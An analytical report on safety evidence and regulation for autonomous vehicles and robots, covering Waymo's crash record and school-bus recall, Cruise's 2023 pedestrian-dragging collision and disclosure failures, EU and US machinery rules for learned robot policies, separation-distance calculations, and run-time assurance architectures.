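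Deaths are still too rare for the fleet's record to show whether it saves lives. Even with no deaths, 271.3 million miles would fall just short of showing, with 95% confidence, that the fleet's death rate is no worse than the American average. Koopman has warned for years against claims about lives saved on so little mileage. Waymo accepts that it can't yet measure an effect on deaths, and points to a simulation of fatal human crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but the simulation can't include crashes that only a driverless car would cause.

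### New cities, weather and software

Whether the record carries over to a new city depends partly on how dangerous that city's human drivers are. The table gives crashes with any reported injury, per million miles.

| Area | Waymo's miles (millions) | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
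| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

Waymo's highest rate is 1.7 times its lowest, while the highest human rate is 3.4 times the lowest. The percentage reduction therefore depends as much on the benchmark as on the software. The reduction is far larger in San Francisco than in Los Angeles mainly because San Francisco's human rate is so high, which may partly reflect differences in the share of crashes reported to the police.

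The software seems to have adapted to Atlanta, the newest of the five areas. The mileage there is small, but the 95% interval for the reduction in injury crashes is about 74% to 95%. Waymo also reports a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, but this is much weaker evidence. Human drivers would have had about two such crashes over the same distance, and a fleet that crashed at the human rate would have had none about 15% of the time.

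None of the five areas gets appreciable snow, and the comparison leaves out freeways, so the record provides no evidence about driving in heavy snow or on freeways. Waymo argues that good results build confidence in its release process, which it will also follow in new places. That argument is fairly strong for another warm city but weaker for Detroit, which EVMagz lists among the company's planned locations, because Waymo would be using the process to judge its software in winter conditions that the published record doesn't cover.

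Rare events can also affect many cars at once. Lung and Carlson (2026) report in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that during a large power failure in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's taxis froze and blocked traffic because the traffic lights were out. Human drivers would have coped with varying success, but cars that run the same software can all fail together. A blocked road doesn't appear in the crash statistics unless somebody is hurt or an airbag deploys.

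Waymo pools every software release in its comparison, because splitting the miles would leave too few crashes for each version. As a result, a worse release changes the total only slowly. Waymo (2026) reported an 82% reduction in injury crashes over the 220 million miles up to March. If the crash rate had doubled over the next 50 million miles, the June figure would have fallen to 79%. It stayed at 82%, so a doubling is unlikely. But a 10% rise in the crash rate would not have changed the rounded figure.

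### The school-bus recall

When an American school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, other drivers generally have to stop and wait. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car drove past such a bus in Atlanta while students were getting off. NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably already happened, because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

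NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's explanation of the fault. The cars had a feature that let them make way for priority vehicles such as buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes treated itself as an obstacle to the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the way.

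The report does not say whether the predictor is a learned model. Either way, a change to one part of the software caused dangerous behaviour in a feature that had worked before. Two of Waymo's release criteria also conflict here. The company checks that cars obey traffic rules and that they don't hold up traffic, and a car can score better on the second check by moving when the first requires it to wait.

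Waymo's field monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, and engineers identified the fault in October. The company began installing a correction on 5 November, 44 days after the first case, and the cars kept driving near school buses in the meantime. All 3,067 affected vehicles had the correction by 17 November, and Waymo filed the recall in December.

The crash comparison did not reveal the fault, because none of these cars hit anyone. Waymo knew of 12 police citations related to the fault between late September and mid-November. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 18 million miles in the nine weeks after the release became widespread. That is one citation per 1.5 million miles, about the same rate at which Waymo's cars are in crashes with a reported injury.

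A lower average crash rate also doesn't settle whether this behaviour is acceptable. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Koopman and the law professor William Widen argue that a driverless car must meet legal and ethical constraints as well as reduce overall risk. On this view, fewer crashes at intersections can't make up for driving past children getting off a bus.

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, replied that the company is confident its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers, according to Lung and Carlson. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses. In Austin on 12 January 2026, the Waymo car under investigation was one of six vehicles that passed the same stopped bus. But comparing the two requires a rate of violations per stopped bus for both Waymo and human drivers, and Peña's statement doesn't give one.

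The January incident also happened after the recall, apparently for a different reason. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary finding that the car stopped correctly and sent a remote assistant a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove on. TÜV SÜD had audited the remote assistance programme only two months earlier, but an audit of procedures can't prevent an individual mistake.

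The car's question suggests that the software could not reliably read the bus's signals, which is a separate problem from the one Waymo described in the recall. In December the company had met with the Austin school district to discuss collecting data on different light patterns and conditions. The data stage of AMLAS should expose this kind of gap before release. Blad reports that Atlanta's schools have counted nine violations since May 2025. If any of them happened before the August release, that release can't have caused them all.

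By late January the Austin district had recorded 23 violations, some after the correction, and it again asked Waymo to stop operating during school travel hours. On 9 November NHTSA announced a new investigation to determine whether the recall had fixed the problem. Most of the incidents it is reviewing happened after Waymo finished installing the correction, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026.

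That is good news, though schools were closed for part of the period and a violation leads to a citation only if a camera or police officer catches it. Waymo could offer stronger evidence by reporting its success rate per encounter with a stopped school bus, a type of measure that Favarò and colleagues list for rule-following. If its cars met 3,000 stopped buses without a violation, the rule of three would put the violation rate below one in 1,000 with 95% confidence. Peña says that the cars meet school buses thousands of times a week, so the fleet might need only weeks of term time for that many encounters.

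## Cruise in October 2023: permission withdrawn after a collision

Driverless taxis need no federal approval in the United States, but California requires permits. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues them in stages, first for testing with a safety driver, then for testing without one, and finally for deployment to the public. The state's Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may charge for rides. Cruise, majority-owned by General Motors, had permission to run paid driverless taxis in San Francisco when one of its cars ran over a pedestrian on 2 October 2023 and then dragged her. Three weeks later the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits.

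Cruise (2024) published two investigations it had commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what the company told regulators but did not interview any regulators. The engineering consultancy Exponent reconstructed the collision. Stanford CIS (2024), a law and technology centre at Stanford University, notes that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that the published analysis is heavily redacted. The times and speeds are probably sound because they come from the car's own recordings, but the opinions about what was avoidable deserve more caution.

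### The collision, second by second

At 9:29 pm the Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. The light turned green, and a pedestrian began to cross on the far side of the junction against her signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

The table gives times in seconds from the moment the Cruise car touched her. It draws on Exponent's analysis and on Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), which merges the timelines of both investigations.

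| Seconds | Event | Cruise car's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian steps into the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −1.17 | She comes off the Nissan | 17.9 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, when the car is 6.55 m from the point of contact | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car's software commands braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
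| 0 | The front bumper hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her | Braking |
| 1.78 | The car stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, with her underneath | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | Its wheel sensors show a fault, and it begins to stop | Slowing |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest about 20 feet (6 m) further on | 0 |

The car used a deep-learning model to predict where other road users would go. The model predicted that the pedestrian would be out of the way in time, so the car sped up by 8 mph while she was crossing its lane. The prediction was correct, but Koopman thinks the car may have broken a California rule on slowing down and taking care near people in crosswalks. The software also predicted paths for the pedestrian and the Nissan that could lead to a collision, but it checked only whether either would get in the Cruise car's way, not whether they would hit each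 other.

Exponent calculates that the car would have missed her if it had requested braking 0.78 seconds before contact, just as she landed in its lane. No detector reacts instantly, so braking at that moment was hardly realistic. But the Nissan had hit her 2.1 seconds earlier, in view of the car's cameras, and the car could have stopped in time if it had started braking then. Exponent nevertheless says in its summary that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's impact, which is hard to reconcile with its own calculation. Exponent also thinks a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her, since people take 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night.

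### Why the car moved again

The car detected a collision. To work out where it had been struck, the collision software looked up the positions of the objects the car had been tracking just before impact. By then the pedestrian was so close that the laser scanners could detect only her raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.

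The car's response depended on this classification. After a frontal impact, it would have made an emergency stop. After a side impact, which the software rated as less severe, it had to pull over to the outermost lane. It was already in that lane and should have stayed there, but its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so after about a twentieth of a second at a standstill it set off again to find a better place to stop.

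Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the collision. Koopman therefore treats it as a case of functional insufficiency, the kind of problem that ISO 21448 covers. The car had also stopped reliably recognising the pedestrian as a person, but this made no difference to its response. Its software treats anything the car hits that isn't a vehicle as a possible person, and the car drove on despite that.

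The pedestrian's body resisted the car's movement, and one wheel spun. The mismatch between the wheels' rotations put the car into a "degraded state" in which it has to stop. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet. The wheel check, a simple external monitor, caught a problem that the cameras and laser scanners had missed, but only four seconds after the car moved off.

### What Cruise told the authorities

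Cruise's remote assistance contractors in Arizona connected to the car within about five seconds, while it was still pulling over. At 3:45 the next morning, an engineer told colleagues in a company chat channel that the car had moved with the pedestrian underneath. More than 100 employees knew this before Cruise briefed the authorities later that day.

In the meetings with the mayor's office, NHTSA and the DMV, Cruise played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that included the dragging. The internet connection was poor, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Cruise had planned to rely on the video and wait for questions. Before the NHTSA meeting, according to an employee's notes, a Cruise lawyer had called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly". City transport, police and fire officials, who saw the video without technical problems, asked to see it again and then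 asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath. Cruise confirmed that it was.

Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging, according to Koopman. The company told journalists that the car had stopped immediately after hitting her, and kept telling them this after senior managers knew that the car had moved again.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and bad judgement, and found that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. This is plausible for the meetings, since Cruise had little reason to show some agencies the full video if it wanted to hide the dragging from others. The statement to the press is harder to excuse.

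### Suspension, recall and the end of the taxi service

The DMV suspended the permit for driverless testing on two grounds. First, the car's behaviour made the DMV concerned that Cruise's test cars would also respond unsafely to incidents involving pedestrians, even though the collision had happened under the deployment permit. Second, Cruise's failure on 3 October to disclose the pull-over manoeuvre had made it harder for the DMV to assess whether the cars were safe.

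The second ground matters for any learned driving system. An authority can't interpret the network and has few test miles of its own, so it depends on the maker's recordings to find out what happened. If the maker leaves out the most important part of a recording, the authority can't monitor the system effectively after approval, however good the software is.

To get the permit back, Cruise had to correct the deficiencies. The DMV asked for a root cause analysis, evidence that Cruise had tested its changes, and an explanation of why it had not shared complete data at first.

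Federal regulators had no permit to suspend. In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 vehicles because, according to NHTSA, the software could make a car pull over after a collision when it should have stayed where it was. NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million in September 2024 for incomplete crash reports. Two months later the company admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

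Losing permission to operate hurt Cruise much more than these fines did. Its chief executive resigned, the company dismissed nine other executives, and in December 2023 it laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). General Motors stopped funding the taxi business a year later and moved the technical work into its own driver assistance programme.

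### When the fallback is the hazard

In a safety case, the fallback usually counts as protection. Cruise's fallback, pulling over, was meant to reach what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the term only means a stable stop that reduces crash risk, not that the risk is minimal. Pulling over is sensible after a sensor fault in heavy traffic, but it can drag a person who is trapped under the car.

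Cruise's car chose its fallback response using the same object tracking that had just lost the pedestrian. A tracking error could therefore cause a collision and make the car respond to it wrongly. A safety case that counts the driving software and the fallback as independent layers of protection would overstate how safe the car is.

Road miles could hardly have revealed this, because the collision was the first in more than five million miles in which a Cruise car had injured a pedestrian, and there was almost no data on what the cars did afterwards. According to Koopman, Cruise staff called the sequence of events an "insane hypothetical". That may be fair for the whole sequence, but engineers doing a hazard analysis don't have to predict how a person ends up under the car. They can start with the person already there, which might also happen if a cyclist falls or a child crawls after a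 ball. They can then put a dummy under a stationary car and check whether the car tries to move.

### Checks that might have kept the car still

Safety engineering recommendations were outside the scope of both investigations. The following analysis is partly based on Koopman's suggestions and is not a finding of either report.

Pressure sensors along the bumper could have located the impact without relying on the tracked objects, and the car could have stayed stopped if the two disagreed. The car already had another useful signal, because its anti-lock brakes reacted when its wheel ran over the pedestrian, 1.6 seconds before it moved off again. Potholes can trigger the same signal, but a false alarm would do little harm if the car checked for it only after detecting a collision.

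The car had tracked the pedestrian for more than half a minute before it lost her. A rule could require it to assume that a person who disappears close to the car is still there until it finds them again. In normal driving this would cause constant false alarms, because people often disappear behind parked vans. The assumption is much more reasonable after a collision, but the rule would have worked only if the car had connected the object it hit with the person it had lost.

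**A stricter rule for moving.** The simplest check would be to stay put after any collision that might involve a person, until someone has confirmed that the space under and around the car is clear. Suppose that blocking the lane has a cost c, dragging a person has a cost H, and p is the probability that someone is under the car. Moving is better only if

p × H < c, or p < c/H

If dragging someone is 100,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a few minutes (an invented ratio), the car should move only if the chance that someone is underneath is below one in 100,000. Tracking software that has just lost a pedestrian can't establish that the chance is that low.

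This rule would probably have helped most, because the car only has to detect a collision, which it did, even if it is wrong about where the impact was. But the rule wouldn't help with collisions the car fails to notice, and it needs exceptions, such as when the car is on a railway crossing. The person giving the confirmation can also be wrong. Cruise's remote assistants rated this collision as minor, and Waymo's assistant in Austin later gave a car the wrong answer about a school bus.

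Staying put can cause problems too, as it did when Waymo's taxis stalled during the San Francisco power failure. Koopman suggests that criticism of Cruise cars for blocking traffic may have encouraged the company to get them moving again quickly. He would still accept a brief wait for remote assistance.

### What California requires now

The California DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, with some taking effect at once and others in stages. According to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), manufacturers must still test with a safety driver and then without one before they apply for deployment. Each phase requires 50,000 test miles for cars and 500,000 for heavy vehicles.

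Driving these distances can reveal gross faults but provides little evidence of safety. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a crash are compatible with a crash rate as high as one every 17,000 miles, about 30 times the rate of reported crashes for human drivers that Kalra and Paddock used.

Makers must also prepare a structured safety case that covers the vehicle's hardware, software and operations. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that they submit a "comprehensive description" of the case rather than all of it. The description sets out the standards and methods they used and how their evidence supports the case. The DMV prescribes no particular standard because it recognises several approaches.

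A description of how the car behaves is easier to review than thousands of pages of test results, but it might not have exposed Cruise's problem. A document stating that the car makes an emergency stop after a frontal impact and pulls over after a side impact would have looked reasonable. The reviewer would have had to ask how the car tells a frontal impact from a side impact, and what happens if it is wrong. The DMV can now request specific information about incidents on public roads, which should help after an accident. It can also restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speed or operation in certain weather.

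Some changes to an approved operation, such as a different level of automation or new operating days, require a modified permit. According to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), modifying a permit brings further mileage and safety-case requirements.

Companies must also report more data, including hard braking, system failures and immobilised driverless cars. Immobilised cars are a problem for fire engines and buses. But if the DMV counts a car that waits after hitting someone the same way as one that stalls at a junction, a company can improve its figures by making its cars move sooner. The DMV could avoid this by counting stops after a collision separately.

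## Factory and humanoid robots: keeping the learned policy outside the safety function

Cruise's fallback relied on the same object tracking as its driving software. Makers of factory robots usually avoid this dependence. A learned policy may decide where the arm moves, but separate safety functions limit its speed and force, enforce a minimum distance from people, and can stop the arm whatever the policy commands. In the EU, manufacturers also have a legal reason to keep the policy separate from the safety functions, because learned software generally needs outside assessment only if it performs a safety function.

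### How a robot reaches the European market

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. It covers machines that can perform a specific application. A bare robot arm has no specific application yet, since it could weld car doors or pack biscuits, so it usually counts as "partly completed machinery". The company that adds the gripper, the software and the fence turns it into a finished machine and takes on the manufacturer's duties.

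That company starts with a risk assessment. It defines the machine's limits, including reasonably foreseeable misuse, then identifies the hazards and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. It must remove hazards where it can, add protective measures against the rest, and warn users about any remaining risk. For example, a worker will eventually reach into the workspace of a box-packing arm to free a jammed box. The company could choose an arm too weak to injure anyone, or add a scanner that stops the arm. A warning sign alone would not be enough if either is feasible.

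The company can then follow harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write and the European Commission lists in the EU's Official Journal. A machine that meets them is presumed to comply with the legal requirements they cover. For industrial robots the main standard is ISO 10218, whose 2025 edition has one part for the robot and another for the complete application. An annex to CEN's *EN ISO 10218-1:2025* (2025), the European edition of the first part, calls it "one voluntary means" of meeting the requirements, although The Robot Report wrote that the standard would become mandatory for access to the European market once the EU listed it. A manufacturer may use another method but then has to show that it works.

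According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the Commission listed both parts under the old directive on 7 September 2026. In April the European Commission (2026) was still analysing which of the directive's standards it could list again under the new regulation. Manufacturers will need that second listing to keep the presumption of conformity after January.

Finally, the manufacturer compiles the technical documentation, signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking. Most machines need no outside assessment. In Europe, Tesla needs an authority's approval, but the maker of a factory robot with a learned policy can declare compliance itself if the policy has no safety function.

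An authority can ask for the source code afterwards if it needs the code to check compliance. The regulation defines source code as software in a programming language that humans can understand, which fits the cruise control from the first section but hardly fits a file of network weights. The authority can also request other documentation.

### When learned software needs an outside assessor

The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories of product that need third-party assessment, two of which concern machine learning. One covers separately sold safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function. The other covers machines with such a system built in, although the assessor examines only that system.

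Suppose a learned policy plans a robot arm's path and an ordinary laser scanner stops the arm when somebody comes close. The policy has no safety function, so the manufacturer needs no outside assessor for it. If the manufacturer replaces the scanner with a camera and a neural network trained to recognise people, the network has a safety function and would need an outside assessor if its behaviour counts as self-evolving.

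The meaning of "self-evolving" is unclear. Most networks stop learning before the customer receives them, and on a literal reading a network with fixed weights doesn't evolve. In *Self-evolving behaviour in machinery*, the testing and certification company Intertek (2025) argues that, under the regulation, what a system can do matters as well as when it learns. It concludes that a network with fixed weights may qualify if its developer trained it to respond flexibly to new inputs. Intertek would gain customers from this reading. But few deployed systems keep learning in operation, as Intertek also points out, so the literal reading would leave the two categories almost empty.

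The Commission's guide to the regulation should help, though it will not be legally binding. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, member states' experts and the Commission endorsed four chapters on 5 November 2026, but the editorial group had not agreed on the text about AI-supported safety functions. A manufacturer can avoid this uncertainty by keeping learned software out of the safety functions.

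Self-evolving control systems designed to work autonomously must also not make the machine act outside its "defined task and movement space", and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times. If safety functions rely on software, the machine must record data on their decisions, and the manufacturer must keep the data for a year. Engineers can enforce the movement space with fixed position limits, but the defined task is harder to enforce because a policy could pack a worker's phone with the biscuits without leaving the permitted space.

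The separation also makes retraining easier. Under the regulation, a change made after the sale is a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer did not foresee it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it requires certain new protective measures. If a customer retrains the policy to pack a different box and leaves the speed limit and the scanner unchanged, the change would probably not meet that definition. The customer still has to check the new task for risks, such as glass in the new boxes.

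### Machinery and the AI Act

Until July 2026, a learned safety component in a machine could fall under both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments in force since 27 July, moved machinery to a section of the AI Act under which most of the Act's obligations no longer apply directly. The Commission must instead add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, quality management, logs and reporting serious incidents. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

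The new requirements will cover "high-risk" AI systems. A learned component counts as high-risk if it is a safety component and the product also needs third-party assessment. The AI Act's definition of a safety component includes any component whose failure endangers people, so a policy that controls a heavy robot arm might well qualify. But if nothing in the robot requires third-party assessment, the policy is not high-risk under this rule.

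In *Digital Omnibus on AI*, KAN, a German body that represents workplace safety interests in standardisation, describes the change for machinery as a late amendment that was contentious for a long time. EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, criticises the move from general AI rules towards machinery rules in its *AI Omnibus deal*. EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, says in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the EU's stated aim is to reorganise the obligations, not remove them, but that the result depends on what the Commission writes. For about 18 months, from January 2027 to August 2028, manufacturers may have to apply the Machinery Regulation without these additions, though its existing safety requirements apply in full.

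### The American route

The United States has no equivalent of the CE marking for industrial robots and does not require federal approval before they are sold. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces duties that fall mainly on employers, who must keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm. OSHA has general rules on guarding machines and on cutting their power during maintenance, but no standard specifically for robots.

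The Association for Advancing Automation, an industry group, publishes the detailed technical requirements in R15.06, the American version of ISO 10218. The standard is voluntary, but after an accident OSHA can use it as evidence that the industry recognised a hazard. Customers therefore have good reason to require compliance in their contracts.

A robot maker can therefore use much the same engineering evidence in Europe and the United States, but the legal requirements differ. In Europe, the manufacturer must declare the product safe before selling it. In the United States, an inspector asks whether the employer has protected the workers in a particular building, possibly after one of them has been hurt. Neither system requires anyone to interpret a learned policy that stays outside the safety functions.

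### Safety functions and performance levels

In a typical installation, the policy takes in camera images and sends a desired movement to the robot's controller. A separate safety controller reads the arm's position sensors and the devices that detect people. If the arm moves too fast or someone comes too close, the safety controller slows or stops the arm. The policy can't give the safety controller instructions or switch it off.

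ISO 13849-1, a standard for safety-related control systems, rates how reliably such a function works on a scale of performance levels from a to e. At level d, the average probability of a dangerous failure is below one in a million per hour. The previous edition of ISO 10218 generally demanded level d for every safety function. The 2025 edition lists default levels for individual functions, including these three from IBF Solutions:

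| Safety function | What it does | Default level |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Stops all hazardous functions when someone presses the button | c |
| Protective stop | Stops the hazardous functions that a protective device, such as a scanner, controls | d |
| Reduced speed | Keeps the robot at or below a set speed of no more than 250 mm/s | d |

A designer can choose a different level after a more thorough risk assessment. Very weak robots that pose no significant hazard fall into a new class, for which level b is usually enough.

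Engineers calculate a performance level from the failure rates of components and how those components are connected. For example, two independent circuits can check each other so one broken relay doesn't disable the stop. This method works badly for a neural network that recognises people. The network can miss a worker in an unusual posture without any component failing, and two copies of it would miss the same worker.

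Testing cannot easily fill the gap. By the rule of three, showing a rate below one dangerous failure per million hours takes three million hours without such a failure. Running continuously, a single robot would need 342 years, and a hundred robots would need more than three years.

### The distance between an arm and a person

Some installations have no fence. Instead, the robot has to stop before anyone can reach it. ISO/TS 15066, a specification that ISO has since merged into ISO 10218-2, contains a formula for the protective separation distance, the smallest gap at which stopping must begin. In slightly simplified form it is

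S = v_h × (T_r + T_s) + v_r × T_r + d_s + C + Z

The person walks towards the robot at speed v_h until the robot has stopped, which takes the reaction time T_r plus the stopping time T_s. The arm moves at speed v_r during the reaction time, then travels a further distance d_s while braking. C allows for how far a person can reach into the area before the sensor detects them, and Z covers errors in measuring where the person and the robot are.

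Take an arm that moves at up to 1 m/s. The usual assumption for walking speed is 1.6 m/s. Suppose that the scanner and safety controller need 0.2 seconds to react, and that the arm then stops in 0.4 seconds at a constant deceleration, covering 0.2 m. With 0.85 m for reach and 0.1 m for measurement errors, the distance is

S = 1.6 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.85 + 0.1 = 2.31 m

If the scanner detects the person at least 2.31 m away and the arm begins to stop, the arm comes to rest before the person can touch it. The table repeats the calculation for other speed limits with the same deceleration.

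| Speed limit of the arm | Person's movement | Arm's movement | Reach and measurement error | Separation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 0.48 m | 0.06 m | 0.95 m | 1.49 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.96 m | 0.40 m | 0.95 m | 2.31 m |
| 2 m/s | 1.60 m | 1.20 m | 0.95 m | 3.75 m |

The distance is 2.31 m whether the arm is reaching for a box or swinging at the person's head, because the formula has no term for the purpose of the movement. The manufacturer can therefore retrain the policy every week without recalculating it, as long as the arm, the load and the safety functions stay the same.

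The speed in the formula must be one that a safety function prevents the policy from exceeding. For an arm moving at 0.25 m/s, the formula gives a distance of 1.49 m. If nothing enforces that speed, the policy could accelerate the arm at 5 m/s² during the 0.2 seconds between a person reaching that distance and the stop beginning. The arm would then be moving at 1.25 m/s and need half a second to brake. The same calculation would then give 2.5 m, about a metre more than the gap available.

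The formula also makes assumptions about the person. For someone running at 3 m/s, the first arm would need 3.15 m instead of 2.31 m. Stopping the arm also doesn't stop an object that has already left the gripper. The Machinery Regulation requires that nothing the machine holds can fall or fly off, so a policy that throws parcels into a bin needs a barrier or some other measure.

Robots may also work within reach of people if their safety functions limit contact force. According to IBF Solutions, ISO 10218-2 distinguishes between clamping a body part, such as a hand against a table, and pushing one that can move away. It sets limits for pressure as well as force, because sharp edges concentrate force on a small area.

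### Robots that have to touch people

A care robot that helps someone out of bed can't stay 2.31 m away from them. It also has to keep holding the person if something goes wrong, since letting go halfway through the lift may cause a worse injury than gripping too hard. ISO 10218-1 doesn't cover this work. CEN lists lifting people, service robots and consumer products among the standard's exclusions, and ISO (2025) also lists medical and healthcare robots.

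Force limits are less useful in a kitchen. A padded robot hand pushing with 5 newtons, roughly the weight of half a litre of water, spreads the force over perhaps 10 cm² and hurts nobody. A knife edge touching 0.5 mm² of skin with the same force exerts 2,000 times the pressure. A robot can also scald a child by spilling a pan of boiling water, without pressing on anything.

A safety function could apply stricter limits whenever the robot holds a knife, but it would first have to recognise the knife. Factory engineers know which tool they have bolted to the arm, whereas a home robot would probably need a camera and a learned model to tell a knife from a spoon, and the limit would be only as reliable as that model. The manufacturer could let the robot use only tools with an electronic tag that a simple reader can identify, but this would rule out most ordinary kitchen utensils.

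ISO 13482, published in 2014, covers personal care robots, including mobile servants and machines that carry people or assist their movement. ISO has been revising it to cover service robots more generally, and the new edition was still a draft in early 2025. It's also uncertain which European law would apply to a domestic humanoid. The Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances that fall under the EU's rules on low-voltage or radio equipment, and a manufacturer might argue that this exclusion covers a dishwashing humanoid.

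### Robots that fall when the power goes

When an ordinary factory arm loses power, its brakes lock and it stays where it is. A two-legged robot needs power to balance, so if a safety function cuts the power to protect someone nearby, the robot falls and may land on that person.

The robot can be modeled roughly as a rigid rod, 1.75 m tall with a mass of 65 kg, that tips over around its feet. From a lean of 5 degrees, it hits the floor after about 1.25 seconds, with its head moving at 7.2 m/s. The fall releases about 560 joules, as much as a 10 kg weight dropped from 5.7 m. A real robot may fold at the knees and land more softly, but if it is carrying a crate, the load could add to the impact.

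The separation distance therefore grows to about 5 m, more than twice the distance for the arm, even if the robot was standing still before it fell. With the same reaction time of 0.2 seconds, a person can walk 2.3 m before the robot finishes falling, and the robot can land 1.75 m from its feet. Reach and measurement errors add the remaining 0.95 m.

The Machinery Regulation's requirements fit such a robot poorly. After a normal stop, the machine must cut power to the motors concerned. A loss of power must not create a hazard, and the machine must be stable enough not to fall over. But the regulation allows an operational stop that keeps the motors powered if the machine monitors and maintains the stopped condition, and an emergency stop may trigger protective movements. If current technology can't fully meet a requirement, the manufacturer must come as close as possible.

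A humanoid robot could crouch or sit down before cutting its power, but its balance controller would then become part of the safety function. If the developer trained that controller, as many developers of walking robots do, the safety function would include learned software, which may need an outside assessor. Engineers could write a simpler crouching program by hand, but it would have to work from whatever posture the learned policy had reached, such as standing on one foot while holding a crate out in front.

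ISO is preparing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that actively keep their balance, whether on legs or wheels. In mid-2025 it was a working draft, with several rounds of comments and votes still to come.

Meanwhile, companies keep people away from the robots. Agility Robotics' two-legged robot Digit began commercial work in 2024 at a warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, run by the logistics company GXO. It carries plastic crates from wheeled robots to a conveyor, in a work area separated from people. In March 2025 Agility announced further safeguards, including a safety controller, an emergency stop on the handheld control unit and a "category 1" stop, in which the motors bring the robot to a controlled stop before the power goes off.

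When a humanoid works behind a barrier, a fall mostly damages the robot and its load, so nobody has to prove much about the learned policy. But customers are interested in humanoids largely because they could work in spaces built for people. To remove the barrier, Agility would need evidence that Digit can stop safely next to a person from any posture its software might put it in.

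## A simple checker around a complex controller

A factory arm can stop from almost any position, so its safety controller can wait until someone comes close before stopping it. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and a two-legged robot that freezes on one foot may fall. For these machines, trusted software has to take over while a safe maneuver is still possible. Aviation engineers call this approach run-time assurance.

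The American standards organisation ASTM has a standard for using this approach in unmanned aircraft, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), also known as F3269. Under F3269, a "complex function" normally controls the aircraft. This can be any software that hasn't gone through aviation's usual checks, including a neural network. A safety monitor watches the function's commands or the aircraft's behaviour. If either crosses a threshold, the monitor triggers a switch that hands control to the fallback, which the standard calls the recovery function. An input manager checks the sensor data before the monitor or the recovery function uses it. Engineers must assure every part except the complex function.

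*ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, traces the idea to the Simplex architecture of 1998, in which a simple, reliable controller protects a high-performance one. The Boeing 777 works in a similar way, according to *Certified Control*, by Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021). Its main controller is complex, and a second one, based on the control laws of the older 747, keeps the aircraft within the limits of the earlier design. The complex function can even be a person, as in the US Air Force's F-16s, where a system takes over from the pilot when the aircraft is about to hit the ground and gives control back once the flight path is clear.

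### When to take over

The right time to switch to the fallback depends on what the fallback can do. Engineers first define a safe set, which contains all acceptable states of the machine. The recovery region is a smaller set inside it, containing the states from which the fallback can always keep the machine in the safe set. The checker must switch to the fallback before the machine leaves the recovery region, whatever the complex controller does in the meantime.

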